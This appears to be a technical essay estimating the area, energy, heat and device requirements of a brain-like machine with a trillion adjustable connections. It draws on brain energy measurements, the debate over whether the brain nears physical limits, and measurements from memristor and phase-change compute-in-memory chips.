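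Neuron circuits can take up much more area than the memory. If each neuron takes the 100 square micrometres that Indiveri and colleagues allow, 10⁸ neurons take 10,000 square millimetres, nearly 50 times the area needed to store the connection strengths at 8 bits each in Kioxia's flash. Digital designs avoid this by having one fast circuit update many neurons in turn, but that circuit then has to fetch each neuron's state from memory, which adds to the traffic. Faster memory also needs more area per bit. Samsung's fast graphics DRAM holds 309 million bits per square millimetre, compared with 447 million for low-power DRAM made with the same process, mainly because the faster chip has more circuitry around its cells.

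The largest omission is the wiring diagram. With unrestricted wiring, the 30-bit identifiers raise the total to 35 to 38 bits per connection, so the machine needs five to seven times as many devices: 13 or 14 wafers of SRAM, a little over one wafer of DRAM, or 18 or 19 flash dies. Every device still reads its contents at the same rate, so the number of uses per second stays the same.

A crossbar needs no identifiers, but it leaves crossings empty wherever the network has no connection. The chip of Indiveri and colleagues has a million neurons, which could form 10¹² pairs, but only 10¹⁰ devices. Its grid therefore has to consist of many small blocks, which can connect just 1% of the possible pairs. If a network used only one crossing in a hundred within those blocks, a trillion connections would take a million square millimetres, or 14 wafers. Smaller blocks waste fewer crossings: in an example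 from Eryilmaz and colleagues, four 32-by-32 arrays replace one 128-by-128 array and need a quarter of the crossings. This works only if the network's connections fall inside the small arrays.

Brains also grow new synapses and lose old ones. A memory that lists each connection's target can reproduce these changes by overwriting entries. A crossbar can add a connection only where two wires already cross, and any other new connection has to go through the routing circuits, whose area the formula leaves unspecified.

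## Calculations of energy, wiring and heat

Every synaptic event uses energy, and all of that energy ends up as heat. For a whole machine:

power = (events per second × energy per event) + power drawn while idle

The trillion-connection machine has to handle up to 10¹³ events a second. Each picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) used per event adds one watt at 10¹² events a second and ten watts at 10¹³. Estimates for silicon range from about 0.1 to 2,000 picojoules per event, mostly because signals travel different distances.

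### Where the energy goes

When a spike reaches a connection, the machine must look up the connection's strength, add it to the receiving neuron's running total, and carry any resulting spike to the next neurons. The addition uses the least energy of these steps. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites about 0.02 picojoules for adding two 32-bit numbers and 1,300 picojoules for fetching them from memory, or about 20 picojoules per bit fetched. At that rate, fetching one 8-bit strength takes about 160 picojoules.

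Fetching is expensive largely because of the wires. A wire holds charge, and changing its voltage means moving that charge in or out. The energy lost with each change is

E = ½ × C × V², where C = c × L

Here V is the change in voltage, C is the wire's capacitance (the charge it holds per volt), L is its length and c is the capacitance per unit of length. A pulse that rises and falls loses this energy twice. On a chip, c is typically 0.1 to 0.2 picofarads per millimetre and hardly depends on how thin the wire is, because thinner wires also sit closer to their neighbours. At 0.2 picofarads per millimetre and one volt, each change in voltage loses 0.1 picojoules per millimetre, or 3.3 picojoules along the longer side of the largest die and 30 picojoules across a wafer.

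Halving the voltage on a wire cuts the energy it uses to a quarter, which saves more than halving its length. Nerve cells work at 0.14 to 0.18 volts, according to Hasler and Marr. A wire at 0.18 volts would lose about a thirtieth of the energy it loses at one volt, but ordinary digital circuits need several tenths of a volt to switch reliably.

Hasler and Marr applied the formula to three distances. For an average trip within a chip, they assumed 1 picofarad and 0.5 volts, which gives 0.12 picojoules. Sending a spike to the neighbouring chip means charging pins and packaging, about 10 picofarads at 2.5 volts, and takes 31 picojoules. Sending it farther across a circuit board also requires a destination address of at least 8 bits, and takes about 2,000 picojoules in total. Links between chips now use lower voltages than in 2013, so the two larger figures are probably too high today, but sending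 a spike off the chip still takes much more energy than sending it within the chip.

### A power budget for a trillion connections

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) collects published speeds and power consumption for several chips. TrueNorth, which IBM unveiled in 2014, processes 26 billion synaptic events a second on 0.065 watts, or 2.5 picojoules per event. BrainScaleS-2, a research chip from Heidelberg University that uses analogue circuits for its neurons, performs 52 billion operations a second on 5.6 watts, or 108 picojoules per operation. HERMES, a more recent IBM research chip, multiplies inside its memory arrays and uses 0.4 picojoules per operation in its more precise mode. If a synaptic event needs two operations, a multiplication and an addition, HERMES would use 0.8 picojoules per event.

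| Basis | Picojoules per event | Power at 1 use per connection per second | Power at 10 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on-chip wire alone (calculated) | 0.12 | 0.12 watts | 1.2 watts |
| HERMES, arrays fully busy | 0.8 | 0.8 watts | 8 watts |
| TrueNorth | 2.5 | 2.5 watts | 25 watts |
| One trip to a neighbouring chip per event (calculated) | 31 | 31 watts | 310 watts |
| BrainScaleS-2 | 108 | 108 watts | 1,080 watts |
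| Fetching 8 bits from separate memory | 160 | 160 watts | 1,600 watts |
| One message across a board per event (calculated) | 2,000 | 2,000 watts | 20,000 watts |

Even 20,000 watts is only about what 30 Nvidia H100 graphics processors draw, so power is not a serious obstacle for a cabinet, although it could easily be one for a single chip.

The figures for measured chips are optimistic in one respect, because they come from dividing a busy chip's total power by the number of events per second, and a brain-like network would leave the chip mostly idle. At 26 billion events a second, TrueNorth uses each of its 256 million connections about 100 times a second. A trillion connections would need about 3,900 such chips, which would draw 254 watts at that rate. If each connection were used once a second, the chips would draw between 2.5 and 254 watts, depending on how much they draw when idle.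 The figure for HERMES has a similar problem, because its array uses nearly as much energy for a few inputs as for many.

Memory that keeps its contents without power, such as flash cells or memristors, would help here. Katti and colleagues point out that SRAM and DRAM draw power constantly to hold their data. Avoiding that draw matters a lot when the machine uses each connection only once a second.

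The last row of the table assumes a separate message for every connection, which is unnecessary because a spike can cross the board once and the receiving chip can then look up all its local targets. With 10⁸ to 10⁹ neurons each firing once a second, one trip per spike takes 0.2 to 2 watts. If the machine had 300 chips and sent every spike to all of them, this would rise to 60 to 600 watts, or 600 to 6,000 watts if each neuron fired ten times a second. Putting neurons that share many connections on the same chip therefore saves power.

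### What the brain spends

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. It makes up 2% of the body's weight and uses 20% of its energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). A machine with a trillion connections has 0.1% to 1% as many as a human brain, so its proportional share of the brain's power would be 0.02 to 0.2 watts. The 20-watt standard often applied to neuromorphic machines is therefore too generous for a machine of this size.

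Measurements of living tissue support the lower end. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) reports that primate cortex consumes 5,000 to 9,000 glucose molecules per synapse per second. Given the energy content of glucose, a trillion synapses would use 0.02 to 0.04 watts. TrueNorth's 2.5 watts at one event per second is roughly 60 to 110 times as much, excluding idle power.

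Brains also seem to use much more energy to move signals than to combine them. *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) divided the cortex's energy use by function, whereas earlier energy budgets had mostly divided it by cellular process, such as pumping ions or recycling transmitter chemicals. Levy and Calvert first defined a neuron's computation, roughly as adding up inputs until it fires, and then worked out which energy uses belong to it. They counted sending spikes along axons as communication. The preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, puts computation at 0.1 watts and long-distance communication at 3.5 watts. These figures cover only the energy supplied by ATP, the molecule that powers most processes in cells, and exclude the large share of glucose's energy that cells lose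 as heat when they make ATP.

In the audit's check, two ways of predicting how many synaptic transmissions it takes to fire a neuron give 2,500 and 2,000, which is fairly close for a calculation with so many uncertain inputs.

The ratio of 35 is less certain than the broader finding that communication uses more energy than computation. An earlier version of the audit gave 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of just over 20. *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma* cites a finding that transmission at synapses is the largest cost, mainly because the receiving neuron has to pump ions back out. Counting that pumping as computation, and accepting the finding's estimate of its size, would give a much lower ratio. The figure of 35 therefore shouldn't be used as a design target for silicon, although silicon has the same general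 problem.

### Hasler and Marr's roadmap

The floating-gate transistors that Hasler and Marr proposed, which are similar to those in flash memory, use each connection strength where it is stored, without moving it. An incoming spike becomes a voltage pulse on the transistor, which passes a matching current to the receiving neuron. The same transistor can learn, because circuits at the edge of the array add or remove charge depending on whether the receiving neuron fired after or before the sending one.

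They expected each device to hold 7 to 10 bits, even at small sizes. A machine with about 10¹⁵ connections, the upper estimate for a human brain, would need 300,000 chips, each two centimetres square and made in a 10-nanometre process. At 30 chips per stack and 100 stacks per board, these would fill 100 boards. Scaled down to a trillion connections, the same design would need 300 chips in ten stacks, or a tenth of one board. They estimated that a digital machine with 10¹⁵ connections would need 10 to 20 million chips.

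Their case for analogue circuits relied partly on a limit to digital efficiency that no longer holds. They expected digital chips to level off at about 6 picojoules for an 8-bit multiplication and addition. The speed and power that Katti and colleagues list for the H100 work out to about 0.35 picojoules for the same calculation. Nvidia's speed rating counts some operations that the chip skips, but even double that figure is well below 6 picojoules. The analogue multipliers of 2013 took 0.1 to 1 picojoule. Analogue designs still have the advantage of using connection strengths where they are stored.

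The roadmap's estimate of the brain's efficiency also needs caution. Hasler and Marr put the brain eight or nine orders of magnitude ahead of digital computers by assuming that every neuron constantly does something like picking out a word from speech. This assumption implies 10²⁰ multiplications and additions a second for the whole brain, at least a thousand times the top of the range from the method Carlsmith trusts most. Using his numbers would shrink the brain's lead by at least the same factor.

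Thermal noise limits how much energy analogue circuits can save, because smaller capacitances need less energy but leave the signal more disturbed by random thermal motion. By their figures, a capacitance of 1 femtofarad (a thousandth of a picofarad) gives about 3.7 bits of precision, and 10 femtofarads gives 5.3 bits. Each further bit needs four times the capacitance, and therefore about four times the energy at a fixed voltage, so eight bits would take about 400 femtofarads. Using five bits per connection instead of eight therefore saves a much larger share of the energy in an analogue machine than in a digital memory, where the saving is little more than a third.

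Communication limits the roadmap most. If 10¹² neurons (an older, higher estimate for the brain) each fired once a second, sending every spike just to the neighbouring chip would take about 30 watts, more than the whole brain uses. One watt would be enough to send only 0.05% of spikes across a board, or 0.001% between boards. If the routing table were kept on another chip, looking up addresses would take 500 watts in total, at 500 picojoules per lookup.

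The proposed solution is to copy the cortex, where more than 90% of neurons connect mainly to others nearby and most fire rarely. This restriction is severe for a human-sized machine running on 20 watts. A machine with a trillion connections emits at least a thousand times fewer spikes than the roadmap's example, so it can send far more of them over long distances. The roadmap is therefore more persuasive for a mouse-sized machine like this than for the human-sized machine it mainly discusses.

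### Whether the brain is close to a physical limit

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, has argued that the brain is already close to the best that any practical 10-watt computer could do. He was interested in how quickly AI could outgrow human abilities, and hardware would have less room to improve if the brain were already near the limits. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, posted by another user of the forum LessWrong, includes Cannell's own summary of his argument.

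Cannell starts from the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit can release. It equals kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Fast and reliable switching needs many times more. Components can't shrink much below a few nanometres, and a wire is in effect a row of such components, each passing a bit to the next, so sending a bit also dissipates energy in every few nanometres of wire. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, could escape the limit in principle, but Cannell considers them too slow, too bulky or too sensitive to errors. He concludes that brains and chips are both near the same frontier of energy efficiency.

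The step about wires has drawn the most technical criticism. In Cannell's model, moving a bit takes roughly one electron at one volt for every 1.23 nanometres, or 0.13 picojoules per millimetre. Critics replied that electrons move through a metal crystal as waves instead of hopping from cell to cell, and that the energy lost depends on voltage and capacitance, with no minimum charge for each nanometre. Cannell answered that longer steps would need higher voltages to remain reliable. He added that his model implies a capacitance of 0.13 picofarads per millimetre, almost exactly what a simple calculation gives for real wires. He thought this could hardly be a coincidence.

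The match holds at one volt, but it doesn't establish a lower bound, because the same wire loses only a quarter as much energy at half a volt. Long cables can use even less. Ethernet equipment sends 10 billion bits a second each way over 100 metres of copper with 2 to 5 watts at each end, which is 2 to 5 picojoules per bit per metre, compared with 130 in Cannell's model. The cable uses less energy because the sender launches a pulse that travels along the copper, and doesn't have to charge the full length for each bit. Thin wires on a chip have too much resistance to work this way over long distances. Cannell does allow for low-loss links that take up far more space, so his figure is best read as an estimate for dense wiring at about one volt.

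Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raised a separate objection on the same page. A single spike at a synapse releases around 10,000 molecules of transmitter and sends thousands of ions through membranes, and the neuron then has to pump them all back. Each of these steps is irreversible, so he could not see how the total could be within a factor of a thousand of the thermodynamic limit. Cannell replied that a synapse stores a strength of several bits, multiplies an incoming signal by it and updates it, which is far more than flipping a bit, and that an analogue multiplication needs many charge carriers to rise above the noise. Yudkowsky answered that this still didn't explain why a synapse needs so many molecules.

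Assuming one event a second, the glucose measurements imply that each synaptic event uses roughly ten million times the Landauer limit, a gap that Cannell has to explain. Levy and Calvert find an even larger gap, a factor of 10⁸, between a neuron's computation and the ideal. They measure the bits that a neuron computes, while Cannell counts the work done at each of its thousands of synapses, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But nobody in the exchange derived the factor of ten million from the accuracy a synapse needs, so the claim that the brain is near a limit remains a plausible conjecture.

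The Landauer limit and the difficulty of practical reversible computing were disputed much less. In any case, the argument has little bearing on whether a trillion-connection machine can be built. If Cannell is right, such a machine can't get far below the brain's 0.02 to 0.2 watts, and the only figure in the power budget close to that is a calculation for bare wires. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who disputed the wire losses, thought the question hardly mattered in practice, because even a machine that drew a thousand times a human brain's power would cost less per hour in electricity than his local minimum wage.

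### Shorter wires and trapped heat

Stacking is the most direct way to shorten wires. Storing a trillion strengths at 8 bits takes about 18,000 square millimetres of DRAM. In a single layer, this would form a square 134 millimetres on a side, and driving a wire along one side would take about 13 picojoules. In a stack of 12 layers, each side would be 39 millimetres, and driving a wire along it would take about 4 picojoules. The vertical distance through the stack would be less than a millimetre. Hasler and Marr expected stacking to reduce the capacitance between chips by a factor of ten.

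Stacking circuits in layers concentrates heat faster than it saves energy. With n layers, horizontal wires are shorter by a factor of √n, but the surface available for cooling is smaller by a factor of n. Even if all the energy went into those wires, each square centimetre of surface would have to carry away √n times as much heat.

Layers far from the cooled surface have a further problem, since their heat must pass through all the others. If every layer gives off q watts per square centimetre and each layer with its joint has thermal resistance r, the farthest layer is hotter than the cooled surface by

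temperature rise = q × r × n(n + 1) ÷ 2

Doubling the number of layers therefore makes the rise nearly four times as large. If r is 0.1 degrees for each watt per square centimetre, a plausible value for a thin bonded joint, 25 watts spread evenly through the 12-layer DRAM stack would warm the farthest layer by only about one degree. At 1,600 watts, the power needed to fetch every strength from separate memory ten times a second, the rise would be about 70 degrees. DRAM leaks charge faster when hot and needs extra refreshing above about 85°C, so it would be very hard to keep the stack cool enough. A stacked machine must keep its energy per event to a few picojoules or use its connections less often.

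Katti and colleagues estimate that energy grows with the cube of the system's size when memory and processor are separate, and with its square when small memories sit beside the circuits that use them. In stacked designs, they estimate that it grows with the 3/2 power, again provided that signals are sparse enough to limit the heat. A tenfold increase in size would multiply energy by 1,000, 100 or about 32, respectively. Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, say that the brain's energy use grows only in proportion to its number of neurons. Part of the difference arises because a neuron in a larger brain doesn't connect to all the extra neurons. Energy use in hardware for such a network wouldn't have to grow with the cube of its size.

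Recent proposals for cutting communication mostly combine short wires with fewer signals. Katti and colleagues favour a chip with digital control at the bottom, fast memory above it and arrays that compute in place on top. They acknowledge that no current approach matches the brain's power per neuron. *Making BREAD* attributes part of the brain's efficiency to three-dimensional wiring, with dense local connections and few distant ones. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* suggests that each artificial neuron's branches process inputs before passing them to the cell body, so that the network has less to send. This doesn't depend on stacking, so it should also help a flat chip, but it makes each neuron circuit more complicated.

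### The energy cost of changing strengths

In most memories that keep their contents without power, writing takes much more energy than reading because an energy barrier protects each stored value. The barrier must be high enough to stop random thermal motion from soon erasing the value, but raising it increases the energy needed for each deliberate change. *Estimation of Energy-dissipation Lower-bounds for Neuromorphic Learning-in-memory* (Chen, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) gives barriers of up to 1 picojoule for resistive memristors and about 0.01 picojoules for floating gates.

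If each connection had 1 to 10 events per second and every event changed its strength, crossing these barriers would take 1 to 10 watts with such memristors and 0.01 to 0.1 watts with floating gates. Rewriting each connection only every few minutes would cut the memristor figure to less than 0.01 watts. Real devices need more, because the circuits that raise the voltage and check the result also use power, but the energy needed for writing looks manageable unless those circuits multiply it by a hundred or more.

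Chen and colleagues ask how much less a better memory could use. They distinguish the cost of fetching strengths, the cost of rewriting them precisely, and the cost of moving them between short-term and long-term storage. Computing inside the memory removes only the fetching. In their idealised design, the barrier starts low, while strengths are still changing a lot, and rises as learning settles. Early changes are then cheap, and the machine pays for long-term storage only once the values are worth keeping. The total energy for a learning task is approximately

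E = N × (kT ÷ δ) × s + M × kT × ln(1 ÷ δ)

N is the number of operations, M is the number of connections and δ is the precision, which is 2⁻¹⁶ for 16 bits. The factor s is at most 1 and depends on how quickly the updates slow down. For large N, the first term accounts for nearly all the energy and doubles with every extra bit of precision.

They apply this to a model with 10¹⁵ connections. Extrapolating from existing AI models, they assume that training it takes 10²⁸ operations, which would use about 10¹⁷ joules on hardware like today's. Their bound is between 6 × 10¹¹ and 2.7 × 10¹² joules, at least tens of thousands of times lower. The trend they use is linear at this scale, so a model with a trillion connections would take a thousandth as much energy, which is 160 to 750 kilowatt-hours at the bound and about 28 million on current hardware.

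The gap shows how much improvement is physically possible, but no known device comes near the bound. The calculation assumes that the designer knows in advance how each barrier should rise and that the circuits driving the memory lose no energy. It also treats successive updates as unrelated, although common training methods produce correlated ones. A design that exploited these correlations might use less energy than calculated, so the result is a lower bound only for the idealised process.

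## Laboratory measurements of adjustable connection devices

The area and energy calculations assume a device that stores several bits, retains them, and survives frequent rewriting. We can check each assumption against measurements of chips with millions of adjustable devices.

### How four devices store a strength

A floating-gate transistor, the device in flash memory, has an extra electrode sealed inside insulation. A high voltage pushes electrons through the insulation onto this electrode or pulls them off, and small changes in the trapped charge give intermediate connection strengths. Commercial flash chips already do this in hundreds of billions of cells each, far more than with any other device discussed here. But every write slightly damages the insulation, so cells typically wear out after 1,000 to 100,000 writes.

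A phase-change cell contains a small piece of alloy, usually of germanium, antimony and tellurium, which conducts well as a crystal and poorly as a disordered glass. A short, strong current melts part of the alloy, which then cools too fast to crystallise. A longer, weaker current warms the glass until crystals form again. *Drift-free memory material for wide-temperature neuromorphic computing* (Tang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that varying the ratio of glass to crystal gives one cell several intermediate resistances, so each connection needs fewer cells.

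In most resistive memristors, a thin layer of metal oxide separates two electrodes. A voltage displaces atoms in the oxide until a narrow conducting path forms, and an opposite voltage breaks the path. In Quanta Magazine's *New Chip Expands the Possibilities for AI*, the Stanford engineer H.-S. Philip Wong compares the path to lightning because it differs every time it forms. Each write therefore gives a slightly different result. Some newer designs, such as the one in *Multi-level, forming and filament free, bulk switching trilayer RRAM for neuromorphic computing*, change the conductance throughout the layer instead of along a single path.

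A ferroelectric material has a built-in electrical polarisation that a voltage can reverse. It has many small regions, and a weak pulse reverses only some of them, which gives intermediate states. In a transistor's gate, the material's net polarisation sets how much current passes. Writing takes very little energy because it needs a voltage but almost no steady current. Ferroelectric transistors usually wear out much sooner than ferroelectric capacitors because charge gets trapped next to the silicon. The larger computing chips described below all use memristors or phase-change cells.

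### Multiplying with a grid of devices

The current through a device equals the voltage across it times its conductance, which engineers measure in siemens. Ten microsiemens is the same as a resistance of 100,000 ohms. In a crossbar with two rows and two columns, suppose the inputs are 0.2 volts on the first row and 0.1 volts on the second:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.2 volts | 10 microsiemens, passes 2 microamps | 30 microsiemens, passes 6 microamps |
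| Row 2, at 0.1 volts | 40 microsiemens, passes 4 microamps | 20 microsiemens, passes 2 microamps |
| Current out of the column | 6 microamps | 8 microamps |

The grid does four multiplications and two additions at once, and a converter at the end of each column turns the current into a number. Conductance can't be negative, so designers usually give each connection at least two devices and subtract one current from the other.

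Any error in a stored strength causes an error in the result. If the first device's conductance were 12 microsiemens instead of 10, column 1 would give 6.4 microamps, 7% too high. In a large grid, random errors partly cancel.

### NeuRRAM

*A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* (Wan, Kubendran and colleagues, 2022) describes NeuRRAM, which has 48 cores with 256 by 256 memristors each. The chip has about 3 million memristors in total, or about 1.6 million connections at two memristors per connection.

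A single pulse can't set a memristor accurately, so the chip adjusts it in small steps. It applies a one-microsecond pulse and reads the conductance. If the conductance is still too low, the chip raises the voltage by 0.1 volts for the next pulse. If the conductance overshoots the target, the chip reverses the voltage to bring it back. Wan and colleagues used conductances from 1 to 40 microsiemens and accepted any result within 1 microsiemens of the target. With a limit of 30 reversals, 99% of the memristors met this tolerance, after an average of 8.5 pulses.

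Most of the error appears after writing has finished. Within about a second, the conductances shift at random, with an average standard deviation of 2.8 microsiemens. Three rounds of finding and rewriting the devices that had moved too far reduced this to about 2 microsiemens.

The number of usable levels depends on how many errors a network can tolerate. If levels are 4 microsiemens apart, about ten fit in the range, but roughly a third of devices end up closer to a neighbouring level than to the intended one. At 8 microsiemens, only about five fit, and about 5% of devices end up at the wrong level. Using two devices per connection nearly doubles the number of levels, because the second device supplies negative strengths.

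An artificial neural network can work without clearly separate levels if its training includes similar noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard test of sorting small photographs into ten categories, training with noise raised accuracy under noisy conditions from 25% to 86%. The NeuRRAM chip reached 85.7%, compared with 87.0% for software using 4-bit connection strengths. It also scored 99.0% on handwritten digits and 84.7% on spoken commands.

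Running many cores at once lowered the accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 83.7%. To compensate, Wan and colleagues loaded the network one layer at a time, measured each layer's output on the chip, and retrained the layers still in software. This fits the network to the errors of one chip. The network used only 17.6% of the memristors in its cores on average, because its layers didn't match the shape of the grids.

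### IBM's phase-change chips

HERMES, the IBM chip in the power budget above, has more connections and is made with a newer manufacturing process. *A 64-core mixed-signal in-memory compute chip based on phase-change memory* (Le Gallo, Khaddam-Aljameh and colleagues, 2022) describes its 64 cores, which have 65,536 connections each, or 4.2 million altogether. Each connection has four phase-change cells, two for positive strengths and two for negative ones. More than 99% of the connections on 63 of the cores, and 98.4% on the remaining core, could reach both a clearly low and a clearly high conductance.

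Le Gallo and colleagues loaded random strengths onto the chip and compared its multiplications with exact results. With one cell per strength, the chip was about as accurate as a digital processor with 3-bit strengths. With two cells, its accuracy was between 3 and 4 bits. Averaging should give roughly this improvement, because two cells double the range but increase random error only by a factor of √2, a gain of half a bit. By the same rule, each extra bit takes four times as many cells, so going from 3.5 to 5 bits would take eight times as many. Designers can avoid this by giving the cells different weights, like the digits of a number, but then errors in the most significant cell matter more.

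The loss of precision did little harm on the chosen tasks. A network running on HERMES scored 92.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.7% for the same network in software. A photo-captioning network that used nearly all of the chip's 4.2 million connections did essentially as well as its software version. Both networks had been trained on ordinary computers with added noise, and a separate chip on the test board carried data between layers.

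Phase-change cells also drift, because the glass slowly settles into a more stable arrangement and conducts less. Le Gallo and colleagues describe this with

G(t) = G(t₀) × (t ÷ t₀)^(−ν)

where G(t₀) is the conductance at an early time t₀ and ν sets the speed of the drift. If ν is 0.05, a plausible value for a mostly glassy cell, the conductance falls by 11% each time the elapsed time grows tenfold. If every cell drifted equally, the chip could correct for it by scaling up all its results. But ν differs between cells. Two cells with the same starting conductance and ν values of 0.04 and 0.06 would differ by a fifth once the elapsed time had grown 100,000-fold, which is about a day if t₀ is one second. HERMES rescales the results of each core, but this can't correct the differences between its cells, so accuracy slowly declines until someone rewrites them.

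*An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* (Ambrogio, Narayanan and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger IBM design. According to *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips*, five chips with more than 140 million phase-change cells in total ran a speech-transcription network of 45 million connection strengths, with accuracy close to that of software. The five chips together held ten times as many connections as HERMES, but only about twice as many per chip.

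### A chip that uses drift

In *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors*, Cai, Tao and colleagues (2026), led by Yang Yuchao of Peking University, describe a chip that uses drift as part of its calculation. The chip is designed to solve equations in which a neural network determines how a shape changes over time. Computers solve such equations in steps. Large steps are fast but inaccurate, so an ordinary solver repeatedly checks its error and adjusts the step size.

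On the new chip, the conductance of a phase-change cell represents the step size. Maier (2026) explains in *Turning a Flaw into Feature* that the cell's drift changes the step size in a known way, which replaces much of the digital searching. If the error is still too large, the chip rewrites the cell and lets it drift again. Other phase-change cells, with up to 16 levels each, store the neural network's connection strengths and do its multiplications. The drift is predictable and controllable within a certain time window, according to Xinhua's *首款神经动力学芯片问世 有助于脑机接口等技术发展* (2026), reprinted from the newspaper Guangming Daily.

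Cai and colleagues' hardware reconstructs the folded surface of the brain from medical scans, taking 2.12 milliseconds per iteration. They report that it runs 3.8 to 36 times as fast as other specialised hardware and 50 to 478 times as fast as Nvidia's A100 graphics processor, but the A100 comparison combines measurements with simulations.

Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world's first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) could easily mislead readers. The chip completes a step of one kind of calculation in milliseconds, and its arrays cover 0.28 square millimetres. The largest grid Maier mentions is 128 by 128, or 16,384 connection strengths. Maier also notes that the speed-up applies only to this kind of calculation.

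Controlled drift could still be useful in a brain-like machine, which needs many quantities that fade over time, such as a record of which connections were recently active. It doesn't help with storing connection strengths for months. Tang and colleagues' search for a material that doesn't drift is more relevant to that.

### Writing time, energy and wear

Wan and colleagues estimate that writing a memristor would take 56 microseconds on average if the control circuits were on the chip. At that speed, writing the two trillion memristors of a trillion-connection machine one at a time would take three and a half years. If each core of 65,536 memristors had its own writing circuit and the cores worked in parallel, it would take about four seconds. That is fast enough for a machine that rewrites its connections every few minutes, even with several rounds of correction.

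Writing to a memristor takes more energy than the barrier calculation in the previous section suggested. A pulse of 1.2 volts lasting a microsecond uses about 58 picojoules in a memristor at 40 microsiemens, so the average of 8.5 pulses takes some 500 picojoules, not counting the readings in between. At that energy, rewriting a trillion connections every few minutes would take 2 to 4 watts, and rewriting them every second would take 500 watts. Eryilmaz and colleagues report much lower writing energies, around a picojoule, for some resistive memories, with pulses of a few nanoseconds. Those figures are for a single pulse, however, and the researchers warn that one pulse often can't set a precise level.

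Wear is a more serious obstacle to learning. Researchers have switched one array of tantalum-oxide memristors more than 100,000 times without measurable drift. A connection would reach that count in five months to a year if it were rewritten every few minutes, and in three hours to twelve days if every synaptic event changed its strength. Phase-change cells often survive 100 million cycles or more, enough for centuries of rewriting every few minutes. Most flash cells would fail within months at that same rate. All four kinds of device last long enough for a machine that seldom changes its connection strengths after loading them.

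### The distance to a trillion

| Demonstration | Adjustable connections | Shortfall from 10¹² | Factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One HERMES core | 65,536 | 15 million times | 7.2 |
| NeuRRAM | 1.6 million | 640,000 times | 5.8 |
| HERMES | 4.2 million | 240,000 times | 5.4 |
| IBM's speech system, five chips | 45 million | 22,000 times | 4.3 |

Someone may have built a larger array since 2023, but even one with ten times as many connections as IBM's speech system would have to be 2,000 times larger to reach a trillion.

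A flash chip for storage, by contrast, has about half a trillion cells, so factories can make adjustable devices in nearly the required number. The difficulty is computing with each device in place. HERMES takes up 144 square millimetres, and at its density a trillion connections would cover about 34 million square millimetres, or nearly 490 wafers. The earlier crossbar estimate, based only on wire spacing, was 12 large dies. The HERMES figure is about 3,400 times larger, partly because HERMES uses four times as many cells per connection. The remaining factor of 860 comes from the area around each cell, since HERMES uses 8.6 square micrometres of chip per cell and the estimate allowed 0.01.

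HERMES is a research chip, and its designers didn't aim for maximum density. Le Gallo and colleagues say that such chips need to become denser to compete with digital ones, and suggest spacing the cells more tightly or using several layers of memory.

### Why designers keep arrays small

The simplest way to reduce the area per connection would be to make each grid larger, so that more devices share the circuits at its edges. The voltage lost along each row makes this difficult. As long as the loss at the far end is small, it is approximately

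share of voltage lost = r × G × n² ÷ 2

where r is the wire's resistance between neighbouring devices, G is the average conductance and n is the number of devices in the row. Suppose r is 0.1 ohms and G is 10 microsiemens. A row of 256 devices then loses about 3% of the voltage at its far end. In a row of 1,000 the formula would give 50%, but the actual loss is about 35%, because devices that receive less voltage also draw less current. With narrower wires that have 1 ohm between devices, even a row of 256 would lose a quarter. Devices with lower conductance would reduce the loss, but their smaller currents take longer to measure accurately.

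Leakage causes errors when a circuit reads or writes one device at a time. In the 2 × 2 example, suppose a circuit applies a voltage to row 1, measures column 2 and leaves the other wires disconnected. The current should pass only through the 30-microsiemens device, but some also flows through the other three devices, down column 1, across row 2 and into column 2. In series, these three conduct 5.7 microsiemens, so the measurement gives 35.7 instead of 30. In a grid of 256 by 256 identical devices, the unwanted paths conduct about 127 times as much as the chosen device.

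Holding the other wires at fixed voltages prevents some of this leakage, and the leakage matters less during multiplication, when the circuit uses all the rows together. NeuRRAM places a transistor under every memristor to disconnect the ones not in use. The transistor has to withstand the high voltages used for writing, so it is much larger than the memristor needs to be. A dense grid without transistors would need a selector that fits inside each crossing.

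Converters also take up space. HERMES has one for every row of 256 connections, and at that ratio a machine with a trillion connections would need 3.9 billion of them. In many designs, several columns share a converter, which saves area but slows the calculation. NeuRRAM measures a voltage instead of a large current, so it can use smaller circuits. It has one for every 256 memristors, placed among the memristors.

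A brain-speed machine could share converters much more widely than these chips do. In its more accurate mode, HERMES can use every connection about 2 million times a second, whereas the specification requires at most 10. If thousands of columns shared a converter, it would add almost no area per connection. Sharing would require extra switches, and spikes that arrived while the converter was busy would have to wait. Still, current chips are less dense partly because their designers wanted speed, and a slower chip could probably be much denser.

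Differences between devices harm learning less than variation between successive writes to the same device, because a network can't adapt to an error that changes every time. Eryilmaz and colleagues cite tests in which 25% variation between memristors hardly affected digit recognition. In another experiment, a small network of phase-change cells still worked when the variation between cells rose from 9% to 60%, but it needed 11 rounds of training instead of one and used 54 nanojoules instead of 4.

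Most designers therefore use many small grids. In UC San Diego's *Scaling up Neuromorphic Computing for More Efficient and Effective AI*, Gert Cauwenberghs, one of NeuRRAM's designers, describes cores with dense internal connections, like the brain's grey matter, and sparser links between them, like its white matter. A trillion connections would take 15 million cores the size of those in HERMES. Eryilmaz and colleagues calculate that replacing one large grid with four small ones, as in the earlier example, saves 60% of the wire energy, although communication between the grids offsets part of that saving.

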